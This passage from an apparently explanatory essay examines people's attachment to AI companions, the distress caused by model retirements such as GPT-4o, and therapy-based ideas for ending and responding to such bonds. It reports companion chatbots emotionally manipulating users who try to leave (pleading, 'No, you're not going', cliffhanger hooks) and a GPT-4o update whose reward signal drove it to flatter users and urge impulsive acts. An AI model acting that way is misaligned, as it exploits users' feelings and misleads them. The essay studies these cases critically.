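The evidence for the separate functions is uneven. Separation distress has the strongest support, since warm models increased it in a randomised trial. The evidence for closeness-seeking comes partly from a study of 14 Replika users who made the app part of their lunch break or bedtime, though people can form such routines without attachment. Many users, including half of those in the Elon survey, say that a chatbot comforts them when they are upset. The secure base function is the least tested. Researchers would need to show that access to a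 chatbot makes people bolder elsewhere in their lives, but after a month, social health was about the same among users of warm and cold models.

The word "hyper" also needs some qualification. The warmest model did not produce the most attachment, so more humanlike affection does not always strengthen the bond. De Freitas could reply that constant availability and freedom from rejection matter more than displays of feeling, and the trial did not vary either of these two factors.

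Attachment is a bond with a *particular* figure. A frightened toddler wants her own mother, not an equally kind stranger. But participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues formed much the same bond whether or not the model remembered them, and warm models increased their wish for AI companionship in general. That looks more like a desire for a kind of experience than a bond with one individual. *What is Digital Attachment* proposes a separate concept for such bonds, to avoid treating them as either an addiction or harmless company. The new concept may help, but it doesn't settle whether users would accept a substitute for their chatbot.

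An experiment could test whether regular users of a companion app treat their companion as an attachment figure. Researchers could ask them to prepare a speech for a panel of judges, a common way to cause stress in the laboratory. Each person would then talk for ten minutes to their own companion, to an unfamiliar chatbot with an equally warm manner, or to nobody. If De Freitas is right, people's own companions should calm them more than the unfamiliar chatbot does. If both chatbots work equally well, the comfort does not come from having an attachment figure.

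Whether people use a chatbot as a secure base would need to be tested outside the laboratory. Colin, the bus driver, could agree to have his chatbot available only on randomly chosen evenings and to note each night whether he had rung his brother. If he rang more often when he knew he could talk to the chatbot afterwards, he would be using it as a secure base, but if he rang less often, he would be using it in place of his brother.

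## What happens when the chatbot changes or disappears

Therapists treat the end of therapy, called termination, as a phase of treatment with its own tasks. *Emotion Regulation Therapy* describes a treatment for chronic anxiety and related problems. In sessions 14 to 16, which are devoted to termination, the client and therapist review the skills the client has learned, look back at when things began to change, plan what she will do when her emotions become intense, and say goodbye.

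Clients usually respond well to a planned end to therapy. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the feelings they most often report include pride, calmness and a sense of accomplishment, and 69 percent value the chance to discuss their reactions with the therapist. Therapists tend to expect more distress than clients report.

Researchers know less about abrupt endings. *Termination of psychotherapy*, a systematic review, notes that writers on the subject are repeatedly surprised by how few studies of endings exist. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites a qualitative study in which clients who had agreed with their counsellor to stop felt prepared and found the ending natural. When the counsellor or circumstances forced the ending, clients felt disappointed, worried and less ready. For *Correlates of clients'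 emotional and behavioral responses to treatment termination*, Baum (2005) asked 132 therapists, most of them students, how their clients had reacted. The reactions varied with who had ended the therapy, how quickly it ended, and how much control and choice the client had. The therapists' reports may overstate the distress.

Professional rules reflect the same concerns. As Kelly and colleagues explain, under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should discuss the end of therapy beforehand and suggest other providers where appropriate. They should also end therapy that is harming the client. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises therapists to write a "professional will" naming a colleague who would contact their clients if the therapist died.

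If users react to losing a chatbot as patients react to losing a therapist, the loss should hurt most when it is sudden, unexplained and outside the user's control, and least when the user chooses to leave. Attachment theory also predicts that a closer bond makes the loss worse, so users of companion apps should suffer more than users of general-purpose assistants.

### Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

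On 3 February 2023, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. Chatbots that had reciprocated users' sexual advances now responded to them with "let's change the subject."

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. This was less of a surprise, because the company had advertised the new model in advance. But most users lost access to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

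Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, 54,861 in all, in a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Boles gives the main results:

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

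The odds that a post was negative roughly quadrupled for Replika and doubled for ChatGPT. This difference fits the prediction about sudden endings, since Replika gave no warning, but it fits the prediction about close bonds equally well, since Replika is a companion app and had removed sexual intimacy. Two cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The mental health figures are shares of the posts that expressed attachment-related loss, not of all posts, and they are based on words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", not diagnoses. An earlier paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities in January and February 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 before the update to 63 after it, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts. Some users were in real distress,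 but more posts mentioned a refund, rising from 3 before the update to 321 after it.

The size of the rise in negative posts also depends on the method. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply an increase from 25 to 38 percent for Replika, rather than from 13 to 38, although the two analyses cover nearly the same weeks. The difference probably comes from how posts were classified or selected. The rise itself is convincing, because De Freitas and colleagues found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

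A more serious limitation is that posts quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day, so the share of negative posts could have risen because unhappy users started posting, even if everyone else felt the same as before. Reddit users are also more likely than others to use the chatbot heavily, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average person.

Ordinary users of an AI assistant may not feel a loss when they go without it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely and met more people in person. But 84 percent of the participants used AI mainly for productivity, and all had volunteered and knew when they could start again, so the study is weak evidence about people who lose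 a companion for good.

### Whether it is still the same companion

Customers dislike losing any product they use, so researchers need to distinguish grief from annoyance. In the 2024 paper, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things forever and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one. They gave a pet 75, Replika 64 and their favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as *disappointed* at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika, so the mourning ratings seem to measure more than inconvenience.

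De Freitas and colleagues think people mourn because they feel that the original companion no longer exists, even though the app still works. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version. The table gives the average mourning ratings:

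| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about a quarter, though people still mourned far more than when the companion was unchanged. The same offer slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

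This experiment doesn't show that a lost identity causes the mourning, because rejection hurts even when the person rejecting you is clearly the same person. A further experiment, with 302 users, helps separate the effects of lost identity and rejection. Some participants imagined that their companion had become much better at understanding language. They rated its identity as considerably more changed than people with an unchanged companion did (46 against 18), but they mourned only a little more (21 against 14). Others imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands of people and be in love with more than 600 of them at once, and their mourning averaged 40. Users can apparently accept a different companion if it still seems devoted to them. However, the participants were reacting to imagined updates, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

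None of these studies included questions about users' earlier relationships, so their data can't show whether transference makes the same update hurt some people more than others.

### Trying to bring a companion back

What users do after a change depends on what they think has happened. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) at the MIT Media Lab studied this in *"Death" of a Chatbot* by closely reading about 800 posts from five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika. They first used a language model to search 307,717 posts for ones about the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. It flagged 86,551, probably far too many. When the researchers read 500 random posts themselves, only 10 percent were about such events, which suggests about 31,000 in the full set.

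Many of these users distinguish the companion from the company and the model that run it. One wrote that a companion had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", a different service. Another believed that an upgrade to Claude had possessed her "AI soulmate" and stopped the soulmate from speaking as herself. Others described companions as trapped behind a safety layer.

People who believe this have a reason to try to rescue the companion. They save chat logs, write descriptions of its personality and load them into another model, hoping to transfer what some call its essence. One user did this repeatedly with archived conversations and letters, expecting the companion to fail again each time, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Users who thought the companion itself had changed for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept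 that it was over.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the difference with Pauline Boss's concept of ambiguous loss, a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out. After an update, the chat history remains and a chatbot still responds under the companion's name, so the user can't tell whether there is anyone to mourn.

The users who coped best had usually ended the relationship themselves. One had set firm rules, including no last message and no replacement character. Another had realised through talking to a companion that she was transgender, and left because she wanted to live openly offline. Both cases fit the prediction about control, but people who decide to leave may already be ready to. The study also had data on most users from only one point in time, and people who have given up on saving their companion have less reason to ask a forum for help.

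Users of the companion app Soulmate had a few days' notice and a chance to say goodbye before it shut down in 2023, according to Scientific American. Many still grieved deeply, and some held digital funerals.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people.

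Software developers are guaranteed far more notice, even for routine uses such as sorting invoices, than people who confided in GPT-4o every night got in practice. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives developers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action.

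GPT-4o also didn't disappear entirely. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface, and some business and education customers kept it in customised chatbots until 3 April. Ordinary users kept their old conversations, but newer models now answered in them. For someone attached to GPT-4o, this is close to a textbook case of ambiguous loss, because the original model no longer replies but is still running elsewhere. Protests had already brought GPT-4o back once, so users had reason to hope that they would work again.

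OpenAI tried to make the successors warmer. It says complaints about losing GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A week before the announcement, OpenAI also made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users still complained that the new model was cold. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, for which Semafor spoke to four people with AI companions, reports that the newer models don't communicate the same way. Users who had moved to GPT-5.1 lost that model on 11 March, less than four weeks after losing GPT-4o.

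A warmth setting should satisfy people who want a certain kind of conversation, but not people attached to one particular companion. The complaints suggest that both kinds of user exist, but not how many there are of each, because people who are happy with the successor have no reason to complain.

### Planning an ending

Kelly and colleagues want developers of mental health chatbots to plan from the start for how the service will end, as therapists plan for the end of treatment. They classify endings by whether the provider planned them and whether it told users in advance. They also distinguish a shutdown from "zombie AI", a system that remains available but behaves very differently. Replika's 2023 update turned it into zombie AI without warning. The final retirement of GPT-4o was planned and announced, but it also resulted in zombie AI, because old conversations remained available with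 a model that behaved very differently.

Their proposals include:

- telling users at the outset that the service may end, then giving notice and repeated reminders
- "scaffold then fade", in which the program gradually does less while the user takes over more
- a closing conversation that explains the reason, accepts the user's distress as normal and reviews progress
- a copy of the user's conversations and a summary of skills, goals and plans for a crisis
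- referral to other help, with a slower ending for people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts

Nobody has yet tested this package. The closing conversation has the best support from therapy, since it resembles what treatment manuals prescribe and most clients value discussing the end. But people may want a goodbye without being helped by it, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues can't show whether it helps because participants chose whether to say one.

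Users who are told at the start that their time with a chatbot will end may never form a useful alliance with it. Kelly and colleagues respond to this worry by pointing out that time-limited therapies have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones. That is encouraging for a chatbot with a fixed eight-week programme, but less relevant to a companion app whose terms say the company may withdraw it some day, because the warning gives users no date to work toward.

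Fading out a companion is risky because, if it starts answering less often on a company's schedule, the user may experience the same coldness that caused the most mourning in De Freitas's experiments. In therapy, sessions become less frequent because client and therapist agree that the client is doing well. Kelly and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control the pace. Semafor describes Abbey, a 45-year-old woman who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT and is working with a human therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. Unlike a user facing an automatic countdown, she has a goal, someone helping her and a say in the process.

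Companion apps also lack agreed goals, which therapists use to decide when to stop. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose building an ending into the product. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which users know will not last, and it suggests finishing once the user has managed something like contacting a friend. They admit that some users have no friends to return to. Referral can similarly fail when users can't afford or find a therapist. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose models for emotional support, several of whom had turned to them for this reason.

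Giving users a copy of their conversations could make closure harder. Kelly and colleagues hope the copy will comfort people and remind them of what they learned, but the user caught in the "cyclical sequence of pain" used such an archive to rebuild the companion repeatedly. A short summary of skills and plans would keep most of the therapeutic value and be much harder to turn into a replica. But the conversations contain the user's own words, and withholding them would take more control away from the user.

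The evidence also conflicts on whether to keep the old version available. The option to go back reduced mourning in De Freitas's experiment, and Kelly and colleagues prefer continued access over even the best-planned ending. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who think a loss is reversible can stay stuck trying to undo it. Guaranteeing access to the old version until a firm final date might avoid both problems, because users would have time to leave and no reason to try to save it.

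Continued access is harder to defend if the old model is harmful, which is a concern with GPT-4o because some of its warmth was sycophancy. The ethics code that forbids psychologists to abandon clients also requires them to end harmful treatment. Similarly, a provider may be right to withdraw a harmful model that users love, but it would still owe them an explanation and help with the transition.

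Companies now retire models often enough to test how much notice people need. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June 2026, only months after GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. At the next retirement, it could randomly give users two weeks' or six months' notice, with or without a closing conversation, and survey all of them two months after their access ends. The survey would also reach people who never post on Reddit. If the research on therapy applies, users who had more notice or a closing conversation should be less distressed by then, even if everyone is equally sad on the last day.

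## How attachment can be exploited

A company exploits a user's attachment to its chatbot when it uses that attachment to serve its own interests to the user's detriment. A user who would mourn a chatbot will also put up with a lot to keep it, and the company can profit from that.

Researchers can check each part of this definition separately. The provider has to gain something, such as subscription fees or more time in which to show adverts. The user has to lose something by their own standards, such as an hour of sleep they wanted. The tactic also has to work through the attachment, so it should have less effect on someone who feels nothing for the chatbot. The definition doesn't require intent, because a company can profit from a behaviour that its model picked up in training and that nobody planned.

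### What therapists may not do

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as amended in 2017, forbids psychologists from exploiting anyone over whom they have authority, including clients. Psychologists may not have sex with a current client, or with a former one for at least two years after therapy ends. Even after that, they have to show that the relationship isn't exploitative, based on factors such as how intense the therapy was and how it ended. They also may not ask current clients for testimonials, and they have to end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it.

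One reason for these rules is unequal power, since the therapist knows the client's secrets and the client knows little about the therapist. Another is that transference weakens consent, since a client may agree to something because of feelings carried over from an earlier relationship or stirred up by the treatment. The third is conflict of interest, because a therapist who charges by the session earns more from a client who stays in treatment without getting better.

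Chatbot companies have almost the same conflict of interest as therapists. An app that sells adverts earns more the longer people stay, and its managers have no professional licence to lose. The companies also have some of the same power over users. A company holds every conversation and can change the character, raise the price or shut the service down, but a chatbot is easier to leave than a therapist.

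The argument about consent doesn't depend on transference toward chatbots, which nobody has directly shown. It applies whenever a product has produced the feelings that then influence a purchase, as when a man is deciding whether to renew his subscription to a companion chatbot that says it would miss him.

Therapists also have to guard against their own loneliness or desire. A model may have neither, but a company whose staff never meet the user stands to gain from the user's attachment. Rules about how the model behaves will therefore achieve little if the company rewards the model for keeping people online.

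### When the companion won't say goodbye

The most direct evidence concerns companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye. Across three sets of chat records, users said goodbye rather than just closing the app in 12 to 23 percent of conversations. The share passed 50 percent among the longest conversations, so a goodbye tends to come from the most engaged users.

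For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with an app, said it was leaving, and recorded the reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of them judged whether each was manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31 percent.

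The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 US adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table comes from that study, which used a curter neutral reply.

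| Tactic | Jessie's reply (shortened) | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
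| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. News reports often mention a 14-fold increase, but that is the increase in messages sent after the reply, and it looks so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent hardly any. The manipulative reply kept people 82 seconds longer. That is a small loss on one evening, though it could add up for someone who says goodnight to a companion every night.

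In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, people who got the hook were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy carrying on any more, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people wrote back to object. Many were simply polite, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they answered courteously.

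These results meet two parts of the definition. The app gets more of the user's time, and the user spends it on something they had just decided to stop doing. The experiments show manipulation that relies on curiosity and good manners, but they don't show that attachment played a part. Participants had only just met Jessie, and the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. We would expect a needy chatbot to make someone who cared about it feel guilty, but guilt made no measurable difference.

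Needy replies may well work better on someone who has had the same companion for a year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. No one has yet tested these replies on such users.

The audit can't establish intent either. De Freitas and his co-authors write that the apps "actively exploit" farewells, but say they don't know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, optimisation or some side effect of training. The researchers talked to popular fictional characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a user who picks a jealous character may want it to act jealous when they say goodbye. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, though it is only one app and differs from the others in more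 than its business model.

Companies' risk of a backlash depends on which tactic they use. Neediness and restraint made people far more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think its maker deserved to be sued. The cliffhanger hook held people longest and had no reliable effect on any of these, so a company that cared only about revenue would learn to keep using it and drop neediness and restraint.

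On Reddit, several participants in the Jessie experiment compared the chatbot to people they had known. One wrote, "It reminded me of some former 'friends' and gave me the ICK". Another thought of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. These comparisons resemble transference, but they may just be accurate, because Jessie had behaved possessively.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

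A company can also unintentionally produce a model that plays on users' feelings. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

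Developers refine a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click under an answer. A simplified version with two signals is enough to show the danger:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

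Here w is the weight given to users' thumbs ratings, and the main signal gets the remaining weight. Suppose Colin asks whether he was right to shout at his brother. An honest answer earns 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. When w is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. When w is 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes one-third, even if nobody decides that the model should flatter Colin. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI similarly believes that several changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

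Thumbs ratings are also flawed because people give them on the spot. Colin clicks while he still feels vindicated, and a week later his brother has stopped answering the phone. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people's liking for warm models faded over a month while their sadness at parting grew, so a first-day rating would have overstated how much they valued the warmth. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use changes over time.

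OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it could miss sycophancy for the same reason as the signal that had helped cause the problem.

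The finished update was in place for only about three days before the rollback began, too short a time to show how it would have affected users' attachments. But the episode shows how a company can come to profit from agreeable replies that serve its users badly, even as every measure it tracks improves.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let personality problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. But the commercial pressure remains. Two months earlier, user protests had led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

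### When people stay because it helps

Adults are free to choose their own company, even company that others find sad or foolish. De Freitas, who documented the manipulative farewells, found in other work that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. People also return to things that are good for them, and few would say that a novelist exploits a reader by ending a chapter with a hook that keeps her up late.

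This defence is strong for starting or keeping a relationship with a chatbot, but much weaker when the user says goodbye, because the user has just stated a choice and the chatbot's reply is an attempt to change it. The defence also can't rest on usage figures, which don't show whether a lonely person stays because the chatbot helps or because it pleads with them.

A company could test whether the hooks and pleas that keep users chatting have any value to them by switching these off for a random half of users. If those users spent less time on the app but were just as satisfied a month later, the extra time had been worth little to them. If they were less satisfied or lonelier, the feature had some value. The company could also offer everyone a setting for plain goodbyes and see how many choose it, preferably making the offer in the morning rather than when users are trying to end a chat.

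To find out whether attachment does the work, researchers could repeat the Jessie experiment with regular users of a companion app. Half would talk to their own companion and half to an unfamiliar chatbot with the same manner, and each would get either a neutral or a needy goodbye at random. The effect of attachment is then a difference between two differences:

E = (extra time after a needy goodbye from one's own companion) − (extra time after a needy goodbye from the unfamiliar chatbot)

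Users stayed an extra 26 seconds, or about 0.38 standard deviations, when Jessie acted needy. If this extra time doubled when people's own companions pleaded, a study would need roughly 220 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Asking participants the next day whether they were glad they had stayed would show whether the extra time was a loss. A positive E would be good evidence of exploitation if participants regretted staying, but without regret it might only mean that people like being missed.

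### Where the law draws the line

The first American laws on companion chatbots addressed deception and suicide but not emotional pressure. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users at the start, and at least every three hours after that, that they aren't talking to a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

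California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), followed in January 2026. It requires a similar protocol, a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and, for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that SB 243 lacks the rules against manipulative engagement found in newer laws, so an app that reminds a 15-year-old that it is a machine can also tell her "I exist solely for you" and still comply.

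Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship or prolong one. Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

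California added a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

New York went further on 28 October with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to anyone under 18. They include emotional appeals, flattery or sycophancy, any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user, and outputs that "optimize user engagement" at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The act also covers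 general-purpose assistants, and operators must withhold these features from every user until they establish that the user is an adult.

The act applies to what a chatbot writes regardless of intent, so it would cover accidents like the GPT-4o update as well as deliberate attempts to hook users. But it may also prohibit good practice. It bans unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions and the use of what a minor confided about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. A therapy chatbot that noticed a 16-year-old going quiet and asked whether something was wrong would be attempting a repair, and might be breaking the law. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum makes the related criticism that the wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited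 behavior begins".

China's rules on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, protect adults from emotional exploitation too. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exempt work assistants and customer service bots that don't offer it. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

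The central ban concerns catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships. Translations differ on whether these are separate offences. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins them with "or", which makes each an offence by itself. In the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they form a sequence in which the provider flatters users, which makes them dependent and so damages their relationships. On that reading, which is closer to exploitation as defined here, regulators would have to show harm as well as flattery.

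Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of these rules with the first New York and California laws. In her account, American law leaves artificial intimacy to the user's choice and the state intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable. Her description is still fair for how these state laws treat adults, but it no longer fits how New York's newer act treats minors.

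Laws differ on the hook "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." SB 243 doesn't address it. New York's new act might count it as an emotional appeal if the user is under 18. China's rules come closest to banning it outright. Article 19 requires a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids it from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). However, the fines are small enough that a popular app could earn them back quickly if the hook keeps working. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health has suffered.

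## How a model can respond to attachment without exploiting it

Laws against manipulation restrict what a company's chatbot may write to an attached user, but they don't specify how it should respond. For more than a century, therapists have had to respond to patients who fell in love with them, and most still learn to do so much as Freud advised.

### Neither return the love nor forbid it

Freud's 1915 paper *Observations on Transference-Love* considers three ways an analyst might respond to a patient who declares her love, and rejects them all.

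The first possible response to attachment is to return it. Freud thought that if an analyst did this, the patient would get what she wanted but the treatment would fail. He compared the analyst to a pastor who visits a dying insurance agent to convert him and, after a long talk, has bought a policy without converting the agent.

The second is to tell her to suppress her feelings. Freud likened that to summoning a spirit from the underworld and sending it back without asking it a question. The patient would feel only humiliation and take revenge for it.

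The third is a compromise some people thought ingenious: the analyst says he shares the patient's fond feelings but keeps the relationship from becoming physical. Freud objected that the treatment depends on truthfulness, and that an analyst caught in a lie loses his authority. He also warned that an analyst who lets himself go a little way may one day go further than he intended.

When a chatbot writes "I love you too, in my own way," it compromises between a refusal and a full romance. The reply sounds kinder than a refusal, but the chatbot has no good grounds for the claim.

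Freud recommends a course "for which there is no model in real life", in which the analyst lets the patient's love stand and examines it with her. He takes no personal advantage of it, even if she is willing, because he evoked it by starting the treatment. The aim is for her to be free to love someone in her life after treatment, rather than use up that capacity on him.

Freud's evidence came from his own practice. He wrote as if every analyst were a man and every such patient a woman, and he admitted that with some patients the method fails and the analyst can only withdraw. Even so, the psychiatrist Glen Gabbard called the paper the state of the art on its subject in his introduction to a 1993 reprint.

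One part of Freud's method, which he called abstinence, doesn't suit a chatbot. He wanted the patient's longing to go unsatisfied so that it would drive her to work and change. Someone who opens ChatGPT for company hasn't agreed to this treatment, and there is no reason to keep them lonely on purpose. Freud also traced the patient's love back to its origins in childhood. It is harder to say whether a chatbot should try that, but a clinical trial helps answer the question.

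### Who benefits from interpretation

A transference interpretation explains how the patient is experiencing the therapist. Suppose a patient has a headache after a colleague failed to do her share of the work. A therapist could suggest that the patient finds it hard to tell the colleague that she didn't do her share. To make a transference interpretation, he would ask whether the patient also feels that the therapist isn't doing his share.

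Høglend, Amlo and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 100 Norwegian outpatients, mostly with depression or anxiety, to a year of weekly therapy with or without transference interpretations. The therapists aimed for one to three of these per session with 52 patients. With the other 48, they avoided them and interpreted the patient's relationships with other people instead. The same seven therapists treated both groups, so a difference in skill between therapists can't explain the results.

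On average, transference interpretations made no detectable difference. Clinicians rated patients on 100-point scales covering their relationships, insight, tolerance of feelings and problem solving. Scores rose from 62.9 to 69.7 among patients who received the interpretations and from 63.3 to 69.4 among the others.

The average concealed that transference interpretations helped patients with poorer relationship histories but had no reliable benefit for those with more mature ones. Høglend and colleagues had expected the reverse, because many clinicians thought interpretation would make patients with poorer histories too anxious. Among the 44 patients in that group, those who received interpretations finished 3.2 points higher than those who didn't (90 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 5.8). Five of the 25 who received them made a clinically significant improvement on both main measures,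 compared with none of the 19 who didn't. Among the 55 patients with better histories, those who received interpretations finished slightly lower, but the difference wasn't reliable.

In the statistical model, the extra improvement from transference interpretation is proportional to

4.5 − 0.8 × Q

where Q is the patient's relationship history, scored up to 8 for the most mature. The expression reaches zero when Q is about 5.6, and the average patient in the trial scored 5.1. The typical patient was therefore close to the point where interpretation stops helping.

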